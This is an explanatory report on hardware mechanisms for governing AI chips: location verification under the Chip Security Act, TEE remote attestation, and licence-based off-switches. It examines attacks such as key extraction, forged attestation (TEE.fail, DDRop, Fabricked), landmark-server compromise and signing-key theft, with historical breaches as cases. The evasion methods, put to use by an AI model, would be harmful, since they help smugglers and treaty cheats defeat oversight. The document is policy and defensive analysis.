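A smuggler might put an ordinary computer next to the landmark server to relay messages to a chip in China. The relay doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward each challenge to the chip and wait for the signature, which takes longer than a direct reply from Malaysia would. Because relaying only adds delay, it can make a chip seem farther away than it is but can't make it seem nearer.

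A fast reply is therefore strong evidence of a chip's location, while a slow one can have several causes. AI Frontiers notes that deliberate delay would produce such a wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, that it could alert officials. But a congested network or a broken router has the same effect. If 1% of 100,000 chips fail the check at any moment for innocent reasons, officials have 1,000 cases to sort out. The bill also allows companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a failed mechanism, which smugglers could exploit.

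The accuracy of the location estimate depends on how close the landmarks are and how direct the network is. CAIS Action Fund estimates it at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of 20 miles at best from the research centre CSET. Twenty miles adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so even small delays in the network or the chip make the estimate less accurate. An accuracy of 20 to 50 miles is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a data centre from a warehouse across town.

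The system would be cheap compared with the trade it targets. According to IAPS estimates reported in Transformer, the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Worldwide coverage would require 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using servers rented from Google.

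### What a fast reply proves

A fast reply proves that the secret key was near the server, but it proves that the chip was there only if the key cannot leave the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could load it into a cheap computer in Malaysia and run the chip in China. The computer would pass every check and the results would look normal, so the system would lose both integrity and detection, in the terms used earlier.

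Extracting the key is difficult. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. A smuggler would need highly specialised tools and would have to leave the chip working so that it could be sold. But a method that cost $1,000 per chip would add only 2–3% to the price of a chip that sells for $36,000 to $50,000. If extraction took weeks of laboratory work per chip, smugglers could unlock only small numbers, but a software flaw that made every chip of one design reveal its key would be a class break. The next section describes attacks on keys of this kind.

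Many smugglers wouldn't bother extracting the key. The bill does not require chips to stop working when someone moves them, so a smuggler can leave the challenges unanswered and keep running the chip in China. Officials would then learn that the chip is missing and who last had it. This poses little threat to a shell company that has already vanished, unless officials find out early enough to stop its next shipment. It matters more to an established cloud company that wants to keep buying chips, which therefore has a reason to pay for key extraction to make its missing chips appear present.

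Attackers could also target the landmark servers. An attacker who controls one can record a fast reply that never happened. An attacker who can predict its random numbers can have the chip in China sign them in advance and store the answers on a computer near the server. One compromised server could be used to fake the location of every chip that depends on it. Uncompromised servers further away would not reveal the fraud, because each sets only an upper limit on distance and the smuggler can delay the replies they receive. Requiring agreement between two nearby servers run by different companies would make this harder. Renting the servers saves money, but officials then also have to trust the cloud provider's staff and systems.

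Officials also need a register that lists each chip's public key, approved location and owner. The June text allows Commerce to keep a record of locations and end-users but does not require it. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory, partly because a future AI treaty could use the same records. An intruder who could edit the register could defeat the location checks without touching any chips. Marking a thousand chips as scrapped would end the checks on them, and replacing a chip's public key with the intruder's own would let any computer answer in the chip's place. If the manufacturer, the exporter and Commerce kept separate copies and compared them, they would find the change. An intruder who could only read the register would still learn where much of the world's advanced computing power is, which would be useful to spies and saboteurs.

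Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and those chips will pass the check. Faisal reports that separate language in the defence package addresses such remote access.

### Does tracking create a weakness?

The bill's sponsors say in their letter that no tool is foolproof, but that better checks would let American companies sell abroad with more confidence and open new markets. The chip industry has opposed the bill on grounds of feasibility and security.

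The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives responded to the proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account is consistent with Nvidia's earlier public acknowledgement that software to report a chip's location was feasible, and with independent experts' statements to Reuters that the technology was readily available.

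Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia gave no start date. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that the software would withstand a determined smuggler.

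The security objection is more serious. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its products had any backdoors or off-switches, and urged American lawmakers to drop proposals for building tracking or disabling features into hardware. It called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company also worried that foreign customers would stop trusting its chips.

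CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check is not a backdoor. The chip signs a random number, which gives the server no access to the chip's data and no power to shut it down. The check uses functions that Nvidia already sells to customers who want proof of what their chips are running. This argument is persuasive for the signal itself, but the software around it carries more risk, because any code that handles outside messages can have flaws and every chip would run the same code. A central system that collects operating data from 100,000 chips is also a more attractive target than a server that only times signatures, so Nvidia's own tool is a bigger security risk than the simplest check the bill allows.

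However, the group overstates the bill's legal protection when it says the bill explicitly forbids off-switches and backdoors. The relevant clause in the June 2026 text says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The 2025 draft used the same phrasing for mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, which by June 2026 had become "meaningfully undermine".

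### Signals and inspectors

Physical audits do not depend on keeping a key secret, and they work in data centres with no outside connection, where chips cannot respond to a landmark server. But they are vulnerable to deception. According to the sponsors' letter, the accused in the Super Micro case tried to fool auditors by building dummy servers, removing the labels from the real ones with hair dryers, and sticking those labels on the dummies.

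The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on dates the customer knows in advance. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise the customer can rearrange the site first. A company that had sold a tenth of its chips, for example, could borrow replacements for the day.

Inspectors who arrive unannounced don't need to check every chip. If 10% of a site's chips are missing and an inspector picks 50 at random from the register, the probability of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If only 1% are missing, the probability falls to about 40%, and the inspector would need to pick about 300 chips for a 95% chance. These figures hold if the register is accurate and the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake.

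An inspector could expose a dummy server with a genuine label by plugging in a trusted device and having each selected chip sign a random number with its key. If the smugglers had also extracted the keys, the inspector could set a heavy calculation that only a real AI chip would finish in time. To defeat both remote signals and surprise visits, a smuggler would need working copies of the keys and spare chips on site.

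Remote signals can check every chip daily at little cost, while visits require staff, and the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls is short-staffed. A sensible approach would be to use signals wherever they work and send inspectors to a random selection of sites, plus any where chips stop responding without explanation. The bill permits this combination but does not require it. Commerce could instead accept periodic attestations alone, which would be only as reliable as the companies that sign them.

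## Remote attestation and the TEE.fail attack

A chip only has to sign a random number to pass a location check. In remote attestation, the chip uses the same kind of key to sign a report on the software it has loaded, so rules could cover what chips do as well as where they are.

Attestation usually comes with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Cloud companies sell TEEs as "confidential computing". For example, a hospital can process patient records on a rented server, and the cloud company's staff should be unable to read them. The usual form today is the *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. One server can run several under a *hypervisor*, a program that divides the hardware among them. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's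 older design, SGX, protects a single program. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to its AI chips.

### From power-on to verdict

The machine's operator is the *prover*, the party that must show it follows the rules, and the distant party that checks is the *verifier*. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the process, which in simplified form has five steps:

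1. The chip powers on and runs a small program stored permanently inside it. This program loads the firmware, which loads the bootloader, which loads the operating system, which loads the application.
2. The chip measures each stage before running it. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and combines it with the hashes of the earlier stages.
3. The verifier sends a new random number and asks for a report. The chip puts the measurement, the firmware version and the random number into the report.
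4. The chip signs the report with an attestation key. A secret key that the maker fused into the chip certifies that the attestation key belongs to that chip.
5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to the maker. It also checks that the measurement matches approved software, that the firmware has no known flaws and that the random number is the one it sent.

The second step makes the record hard to edit. If M is the current measurement and s is the next piece of software, the chip replaces M with H(M, H(s)), where H is the hash function. A malicious bootloader can't conceal that it ran, because its hash enters the measurement before it starts, and no later program can remove that hash without restarting the machine. The random number prevents the prover from reusing an old report.

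Each AI chip in a server also has its own memory and key. Nvidia's H100 measures its firmware and signs a report, which the confidential virtual machine on the main processor can attach to its own report. The largest models run on many such chips at once, so the verifier needs a valid report from each chip.

### What governance would use it for

The most direct use of remote attestation is to prove which model ran, which the software can support by hashing the weights as it loads them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, describes how a third party could then confirm that a given output came from a specific model. A verifier could also confirm that a safeguard was active by approving only software that sends every request through a safety filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

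Proving that no training took place is harder, because a report covers only the software that a chip loaded. The verifier would have to approve software that can only answer queries with listed models, and require every chip in the data centre to attest that it loaded that software.

The verifier can do all this without seeing users' conversations. Gloria Z argues that safety filters and logs could run inside the TEE, so enforcing a rule would not require mass surveillance. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use similar designs to convince users that the company cannot read what they send to an AI model, so these companies have commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems. A purely mathematical proof can also show which model produced an output, but it slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

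Most customers can't get such attestations yet. Google and Amazon both sell TEEs, but *Beyond Training* found that neither Google's service for its Gemini models nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers verify that a model ran inside one. Ansari considers the technology promising on Nvidia's H100 but thinks it needs more research before governments could rely on it.

### What TEE.fail broke

These uses all depend on keeping the attestation key away from the prover. In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed in *TEE.fail* that a server's owner could get the key cheaply. They used an *interposer*, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker watch the encrypted traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the team built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand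 parts that a hobbyist could buy.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a time of three minutes for the attack. The results differed between the three makers:

- **Intel.** The team extracted the key that certifies attestation keys from a server that Intel's system classed as fully up to date. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer.
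- **AMD.** The team extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature meant to block similar attacks. They did not need AMD's own attestation key for this.
- **Nvidia.** The team did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. They presented a genuine report from a different computer's Nvidia chip as their own, backed by forged Intel attestation, and ran AI software with no protection at all.

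The Nvidia result is the most worrying for AI governance, because a company could use one compliant machine to supply attestation reports for others that break the rules. But the attack does not defeat the location checks in the Chip Security Act, which use a key that stays inside the AI chip.

The attack exploits a compromise that Intel made to protect more memory. The encryption on its servers turns the same data into the same scrambled text every time, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption on existing processors.

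Both Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel's short notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's view that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason.

Each stolen key identifies one processor. A verifier with a list of approved processors could reject a stolen key it knew about, or notice that one processor was signing for two machines. An attacker who owned the data centre would then have to repeat the extraction on every server. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, so one technician spending three minutes on each could finish in about 63 hours. The forged reports would look genuine, so the verifier would have no reason to investigate.

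### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Researchers published at least five more attacks on server TEEs in 2026, three of which could forge attestation reports.

| Attack | Made public | Makers affected | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | AMD | The host server's software | Can run code inside a confidential virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April | AMD | The hypervisor and startup firmware | Can read and change protected memory and forge reports |
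| DDRop | September | Intel, AMD | The server's software, plus one brief physical visit | Can tamper with protected memory and, on Intel's TDX, forge reports |
| Mior | November | AMD | The hypervisor and startup firmware | Can read and change protected memory and forge reports |
| Skyfall | November | AMD | The hypervisor | Can read protected data |

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack related to TEE.fail but cheaper and more active. Its interposer, built from $159 of parts, drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The encryption does not detect this. TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an observer might notice, but DDRop works with the memory at full speed.

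The Fabricked and Mior attacks matter more for ordinary cloud security because they don't require physical access to the machine. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that the server's startup firmware, which AMD's design treats as untrusted, could misdirect the security processor's messages while that processor was setting up the protections. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports a 100% success rate. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes a second way to misdirect traffic on Infinity Fabric, the same internal connection.

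Chipmakers do accept responsibility for software attacks like these. AMD acknowledged Fabricked and has issued fixes for Mior and Skyfall. idw's *StackWarp* (2026) advises operators to install AMD's updates against that attack and, on the most sensitive machines, to temporarily turn off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once. Intel (2026) released firmware updates in August for serious flaws in TDX.

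The fixes take time to reach servers. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's basic fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated 12 August, but server makers were not due to get the platform firmware until November for Skyfall and December for Mior. They then have to pass it on to operators. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before it became public. Anyone else who had found the flaw by then could have been forging reports during those eight months, and a patch would not show which earlier reports were false.

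Chip makers' threat models also exclude some attacks that need no physical access. *TDXRay* (2026) describes how a hypervisor can learn about AI prompts inside Intel's TDX by watching how the protected machine uses shared hardware, without decrypting its memory. Intel's threat model excludes such leaks, and an AMD document also titled *TDXRay* says that AMD's does too. These leaks compromise users' privacy but do not by themselves let anyone forge an attestation report.

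Another weakness is in the connection between verifier and machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a client can check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected the system that WhatsApp uses for private AI processing. For governance, this means a valid attestation report may describe the wrong machine.

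### When the suspect owns the building

A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider can reasonably accept that the makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. The provider has guards, cameras and locked cages, and would lose business if its staff attacked customers. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure places, and some users of TEEs have begun to do this. This advice doesn't help under an AI treaty, because the government or company under suspicion owns the place where the processors are kept.

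A treaty cheat also has an easier job than a spy, because it already has full access to its own data and only needs a false report about it, while a spy has to get secrets out of someone else's protected machine. On Intel's TDX, for example, DDRop could read another customer's memory only in the default security mode, but it could forge the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine even in the stronger mode.

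The equipment for either interposer attack fits within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, although developing the attacks took far more skill than that class has. Later attackers will need less skill because De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their board designs and firmware. A treaty also has to allow for the strongest class, which includes states. A state could buy the same servers years in advance, practise on them, and save any flaw it found until it mattered. It could also intercept servers during delivery.

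Some states also have power over the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to trust that the US government had not ordered them to certify a false key or add a hidden weakness. The United States would have the same worry if China used its own chips. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable to rely only on makers based in one country. Using chips from two countries would help only if a cheat had to defeat both to produce a valid report, since otherwise each government could cheat using the chip it controlled.

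### What a valid report leaves out

Even if the chip works perfectly and nobody steals a key, the measurement may leave out something important. For example, a company could attest to software with a safety filter while an unmeasured setting turned the filter off. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised such omissions in its audit of WhatsApp's design. Similarly, if the method for hashing a model's weights ignores their order, two very different models can have the same hash.

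The measurement also describes the software only at launch, and an attacker may change the software later. A flawed operating system can start exactly as approved and then let someone replace the files it runs. The usual defence is to remove everything the software does not need, such as remote login, and have a small startup program check the rest. Even then, a hash only identifies a program, so an auditor also has to examine the source code and confirm that it produces exactly that program. This is difficult when the software is complex and the company wants to keep it secret.

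A second workload on the same hardware is harder to rule out. The verifier may receive a perfect report about one virtual machine while the hypervisor runs another, undeclared one. The two are isolated from each other by design, so the first cannot detect the second. Even 1% of a large data centre's computing power, used this way for months, could be enough for a banned training run. Attestation would have to cover everything each chip does, and Gloria Z lists this as a problem with no settled design. Power meters, network records and surprise tests could help detect undeclared workloads.

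The verifier has to trust hardware it cannot inspect. Chip designs and factories are mostly closed to outsiders, and a hidden circuit could falsify measurements without affecting anything else. The chipmaker also creates the keys and issues the certificates. Anyone who obtained the certifying keys, by theft or government order, could produce valid reports for chips that do not exist. Letting an auditor into the factory would reduce the need to trust the chipmaker, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

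### What defenders can fix

Gloria Z nevertheless believes that TEEs are worth developing for governance. A long list of flaws does not prove that the idea is unworkable, since complex systems always have bugs, and closed designs make them slow to find. Attestation also makes patching easier to enforce than for most software, because each report includes the firmware version and a verifier can reject any machine that lacks the latest fix. But while operators wait for an update, the verifier may have to either accept vulnerable machines or shut down legitimate work.

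New hardware could remove the weakness behind TEE.fail, though Chuang and colleagues say that stronger encryption for a terabyte of memory still needs research. The attestation signatures will also need replacing, because Intel and AMD currently use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing products.

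Open designs reduce the need to trust a chip's maker. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for the security components of chips, so that rival companies and governments can examine them. Some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. An open design doesn't show that a factory followed it, but inspectors can compare a sample chip against it. Keys are harder to make trustworthy. Several parties could be required to certify each chip, so that no single maker or government could create a false identity. The key could also be derived from tiny physical differences between chips, which would reduce the need for a maker to generate and store it.

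Attestation is already useful against attackers who cannot touch the hardware. A hacker who breaks in over the internet cannot install an interposer, and the software attacks of 2026 required control over the host that an ordinary cloud customer doesn't have. An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud company is such a customer. To forge a report, it would have to break into the host or recruit the cloud company's staff, who could later become witnesses. A regulator could use attestation to check such a developer, provided the cloud company was independent of it and kept its servers patched and guarded.

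## Licences and off-switches in chips, and the record of stolen signing keys

Remote attestation can reveal that a chip is running forbidden software, but someone then has to act on the report. Under several proposals, the chip itself would enforce the rules by ceasing to work unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. The regulator would do this by signing short messages, so anyone with a copy of the signing key could renew the permission too.

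### Licences that run out

The simplest version, called offline licensing, could run on chips that companies already own. In the design that Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes, a licence is a small signed file. It contains a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week of work for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip handles each licence in four steps:

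1. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has already used, and carries the regulator's signature.
2. It records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice.
3. It adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
4. It halts when the meter reaches zero and waits for another licence.

The owner can deliver the file by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. The design relies on permission expiring because an owner could block a command to switch the chip off. Ansari describes a milder version from RAND that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

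Petrie estimated in 2024 that chips such as Nvidia's H100 could get offline licensing through a firmware update within a year. The update would depend on the regulator's key, which signs licences, and the chipmaker's key, which signs the firmware that checks them. A thief could use the regulator's key to sign unlimited licences, or the chipmaker's key to sign firmware that leaves out the licence check. A bribed employee could also sign such firmware without taking the chipmaker's key out of the building.

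### Thousands of switches on one chip

Someone with physical access may also be able to defeat a firmware lock at a single point, such as the chip's check of the firmware's signature. To remove such single points of failure, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block has its own meter, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. Without one, it stops a simple but essential operation, such as routing data.

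Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks contain only a public key, wired permanently into the circuit, so there is no secret on the chip to extract.

The licence issuer, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries, holds the secret key. Petrie acknowledges that stealing this key would bypass the off-switch completely. Destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips.

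### Programmable rules in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could enforce rules such as a limit on the size of a training run, as well as switch the AI chip on and off. If someone opened the enclosure, it would erase the secrets inside and could destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

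Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. The processor might require a signed update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that any k of n approved parties could sign an update together. An update could also change the list of approved parties. A thief with k of these parties' keys could therefore remove the rules, impose impossible ones, or replace the list and lock the real governments out.

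Tamper-resistant enclosures are unproven for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest US rating for tamper protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. These products were built for small security processors, while an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. In interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), hardware experts often said that dedicated security modules on chips would help, but one noted that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained.

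| Design | Who holds the keys | What a key thief could free | How an attacker could disable chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A regulator for licences, the chipmaker for firmware | Every chip that accepts either key | Destroy the regulator's key, or get hostile signed firmware onto the chips |
| Embedded off-switches | One or more licence issuers | Every chip built with that public key | Destroy every copy of the issuer's key |
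| flexHEG | The owner, a regulator or a group of states | Every device, with k stolen keys | Destroy enough keys to prevent renewals, or get a hostile signed update onto the devices |

With a stolen key, freeing chips is easier than disabling them, because an owner who wants to break the rules will install a forged licence, but nobody willingly installs an update that disables their own chips. An attacker can also disable chips without access to them, by destroying the issuer's keys or keeping its service offline. If licences last a day, every chip will then stop within about a day.

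### DigiNotar, 2011

Browsers face a similar problem when they decide which websites to trust. They rely on *certificate authorities*, organisations that sign certificates confirming that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers worldwide trusted DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to sign certificates for any website. *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT for the Dutch government, reconstructs how an intruder used that trust.

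The intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. On 19 July, staff restored a routine test that had not been working, and it revealed certificates that did not match the company's records. DigiNotar revoked the ones it found and believed by the end of July that it had contained the problem.

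It had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which someone used for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, and the interception became public on 28 August when an Iranian user posted the resulting warning on a support forum.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not show that the list was complete. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with their logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines. Some false certificates might have been indistinguishable from real ones, so the only safe course was to distrust everything the company had signed. The Dutch government and most browser makers did so in early September, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Replacing its certificates took longer, so its government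 certificates remained valid until 28 September and many others until 1 November, nearly four months after the first false one. The Dutch tax administration kept using some after that, with extra precautions.

The intruder apparently never copied a signing key. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, and staff activated them with smartcards. Evidence from the logs suggests that some keys stayed active, so anyone who controlled the servers could use the module to sign data. The company had no records of when staff used the cards. Traces pointed to a perpetrator in Iran, but the report does not name anyone.

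### The Nvidia breach, 2022

Intruders have also stolen data from the chip designer Nvidia, which discovered the breach of its network on 23 February 2022. A group called Lapsus$ said it had taken about a terabyte of data. The group demanded that Nvidia remove a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and later demanded that the company publish the source code of its drivers.

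The files leaked from Nvidia included two code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for old certificates to keep old hardware working. Within days, attackers were using them to sign malware. Administrators could block the certificates, but machines without the block still accepted them. Nvidia's public statement did not explain how the intruders had got in.

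The stolen certificates were for Windows software, not for the firmware on the cards, so they did not by themselves unlock the limiter. Nvidia had introduced the limiter in February 2021 to roughly halve the speed of mining Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency. A month later, the company accidentally released an official driver that turned it off on one model. Mining software partly got around the limiter later in 2021 and fully in May 2022, but it is not publicly known whether the stolen files helped. Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining.

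The limiter had to detect mining, so programmers could try to evade detection. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler because it applies to all work on the chip. But a mistake like the accidental driver release could undo any lock that a signed update can remove. Owners can keep using a faulty signed version on any chip that has not yet installed a fix and raised its minimum permitted version.

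### Microsoft's lost key, 2023

The most damaging of the three cases involved a key that Microsoft created in 2016. The company used it to sign tokens, the digital passes that let people into consumer email accounts. In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used the key to forge tokens. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

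Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped replacing them altogether after that process caused a major outage that year. It had no automatic alerts to show staff the age of active keys. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but business email systems accepted it because Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys through one shared service without properly updating the software that distinguished between them.

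Microsoft did not detect the forgeries. The US State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June, and an alert its staff had written went off the next day. The alert used detailed logs available only to customers who paid for a premium service. By about 27 June Microsoft had invalidated the key and the credentials derived from it. It could act within days because it ran the servers that accepted the key.

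The company considered 46 explanations for the theft, including a quantum computer and an insider who copied the key when it was created. In September 2023 it published a probable cause. It admitted to the Board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. Nine months after the discovery, it still didn't know how or when the group had got the key, or whether the group had taken other keys.

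The Cyber Safety Review Board also notes that industry links Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA. Those keys were behind SecurID tokens, login devices that tens of millions of people used. Some of Petrie's backup designs for security blocks would create a similar target. In case someone breaks public-key cryptography, these designs rely instead on a secret shared between each block and the issuer. The issuer would need a database of those secrets, which a thief could copy.

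### Old keys and chips that nobody can reach

Attackers can sometimes forge updates without stealing a key. In 2025 Google researchers disclosed that several generations of AMD processors checked updates to their *microcode*, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, using a value copied from an example in a public standard. Anyone with full control of the machine's software could make the processor accept a forged update. AMD issued a fix, but an owner who wanted to forge updates had no reason to install it. Because of the factoring results of 2026, an attacker may also be able to calculate an old 1,024-bit RSA signing key from the matching public key.

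Several of these failures would be worse if the keys controlled AI chips. Microsoft kept an old key in service partly because replacing keys had caused an outage. A regulator that made a mistake while replacing a key could stop every licensed data centre at once, so its staff would have an even stronger reason not to replace a working key.

Revoking a stolen licensing key would also be much harder. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar through software updates that most users wanted, but chip owners who benefit from a stolen key will refuse the update that cancels it. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state the oldest firmware version it will work with, so that owners have to update in order to renew. This works only while the issuer alone can sign licences, because a thief with the key could forge one that permits the old version. Updates can't help with embedded off-switches, because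 the public key is part of the circuit, so whoever stole the private key could license those chips until they wore out.

Forged licences might go unnoticed for years. DigiNotar's false certificates were discovered partly because browsers checked them when they were used, and Microsoft's customers could see strange activity in their logs. An offline chip sends nothing to the issuer when it accepts a licence, so the issuer would learn of a forgery only if someone examined the chip, caught the thief or noticed that a supposedly idle data centre was using power.

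### Protecting and retiring the issuer's key

Many certificate authorities keep their most important keys offline and use them only in *key ceremonies*, where several people, each with part of the access credentials, meet in a guarded room to sign something while others watch. A remote intruder cannot reach an offline key, and no employee can use it alone.

Petrie's off-switches would need far too many signatures for this. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, the issuer would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. A redesign could approve many requests with one signature, but daily renewals would still keep a key in constant use. A hardware security module would make that key harder to copy, but an intruder who controlled the servers could still use it, as happened at DigiNotar.

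A better arrangement would keep a root key offline and use it perhaps once a month to approve a new working key. The working key would sign the daily licences and then expire. A thief who stole it could use it for a month at most, provided that the chips enforced the expiry date, which Windows did not do for Nvidia's certificates. A chip's owner could give it a false date, but the chip could count licences instead. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits of write-once memory would be enough to count daily licences for five years. A chip with such a counter could reject each working key after about 30 licences, though the more complicated check would make every block larger.

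Splitting authority among several signers protects against the theft of a single key. If licences need signatures from k of n governments, a forger has to steal k keys, while an attacker who wants to stop all licensing has to destroy or block n − k + 1 of them.

| Rule for five governments | Keys needed to forge a licence | Keys an attacker must block to stop licences |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can sign | 1 | 5 |
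| Any three must sign | 3 | 3 |
| All five must sign | 5 | 1 |

Suppose each government has a 10% chance of losing its key over ten years. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least three of the five keys is about 0.9%. But they may not be independent, because one flaw could expose every key if all five governments bought the same security module or ran the same signing software. Governments could also withhold signatures, so requiring all five signatures would give each government a veto over everybody's chips.

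Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. In the firmware version, splitting the licence key would also achieve little if the chipmaker could still use a single key of its own to replace the licence check, so the firmware would need several signers too.

Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips. If 100 batches of equal size had different keys, one stolen key would unlock only 1% of the chips. The benefit would disappear if the issuer kept all 100 keys on the same server.

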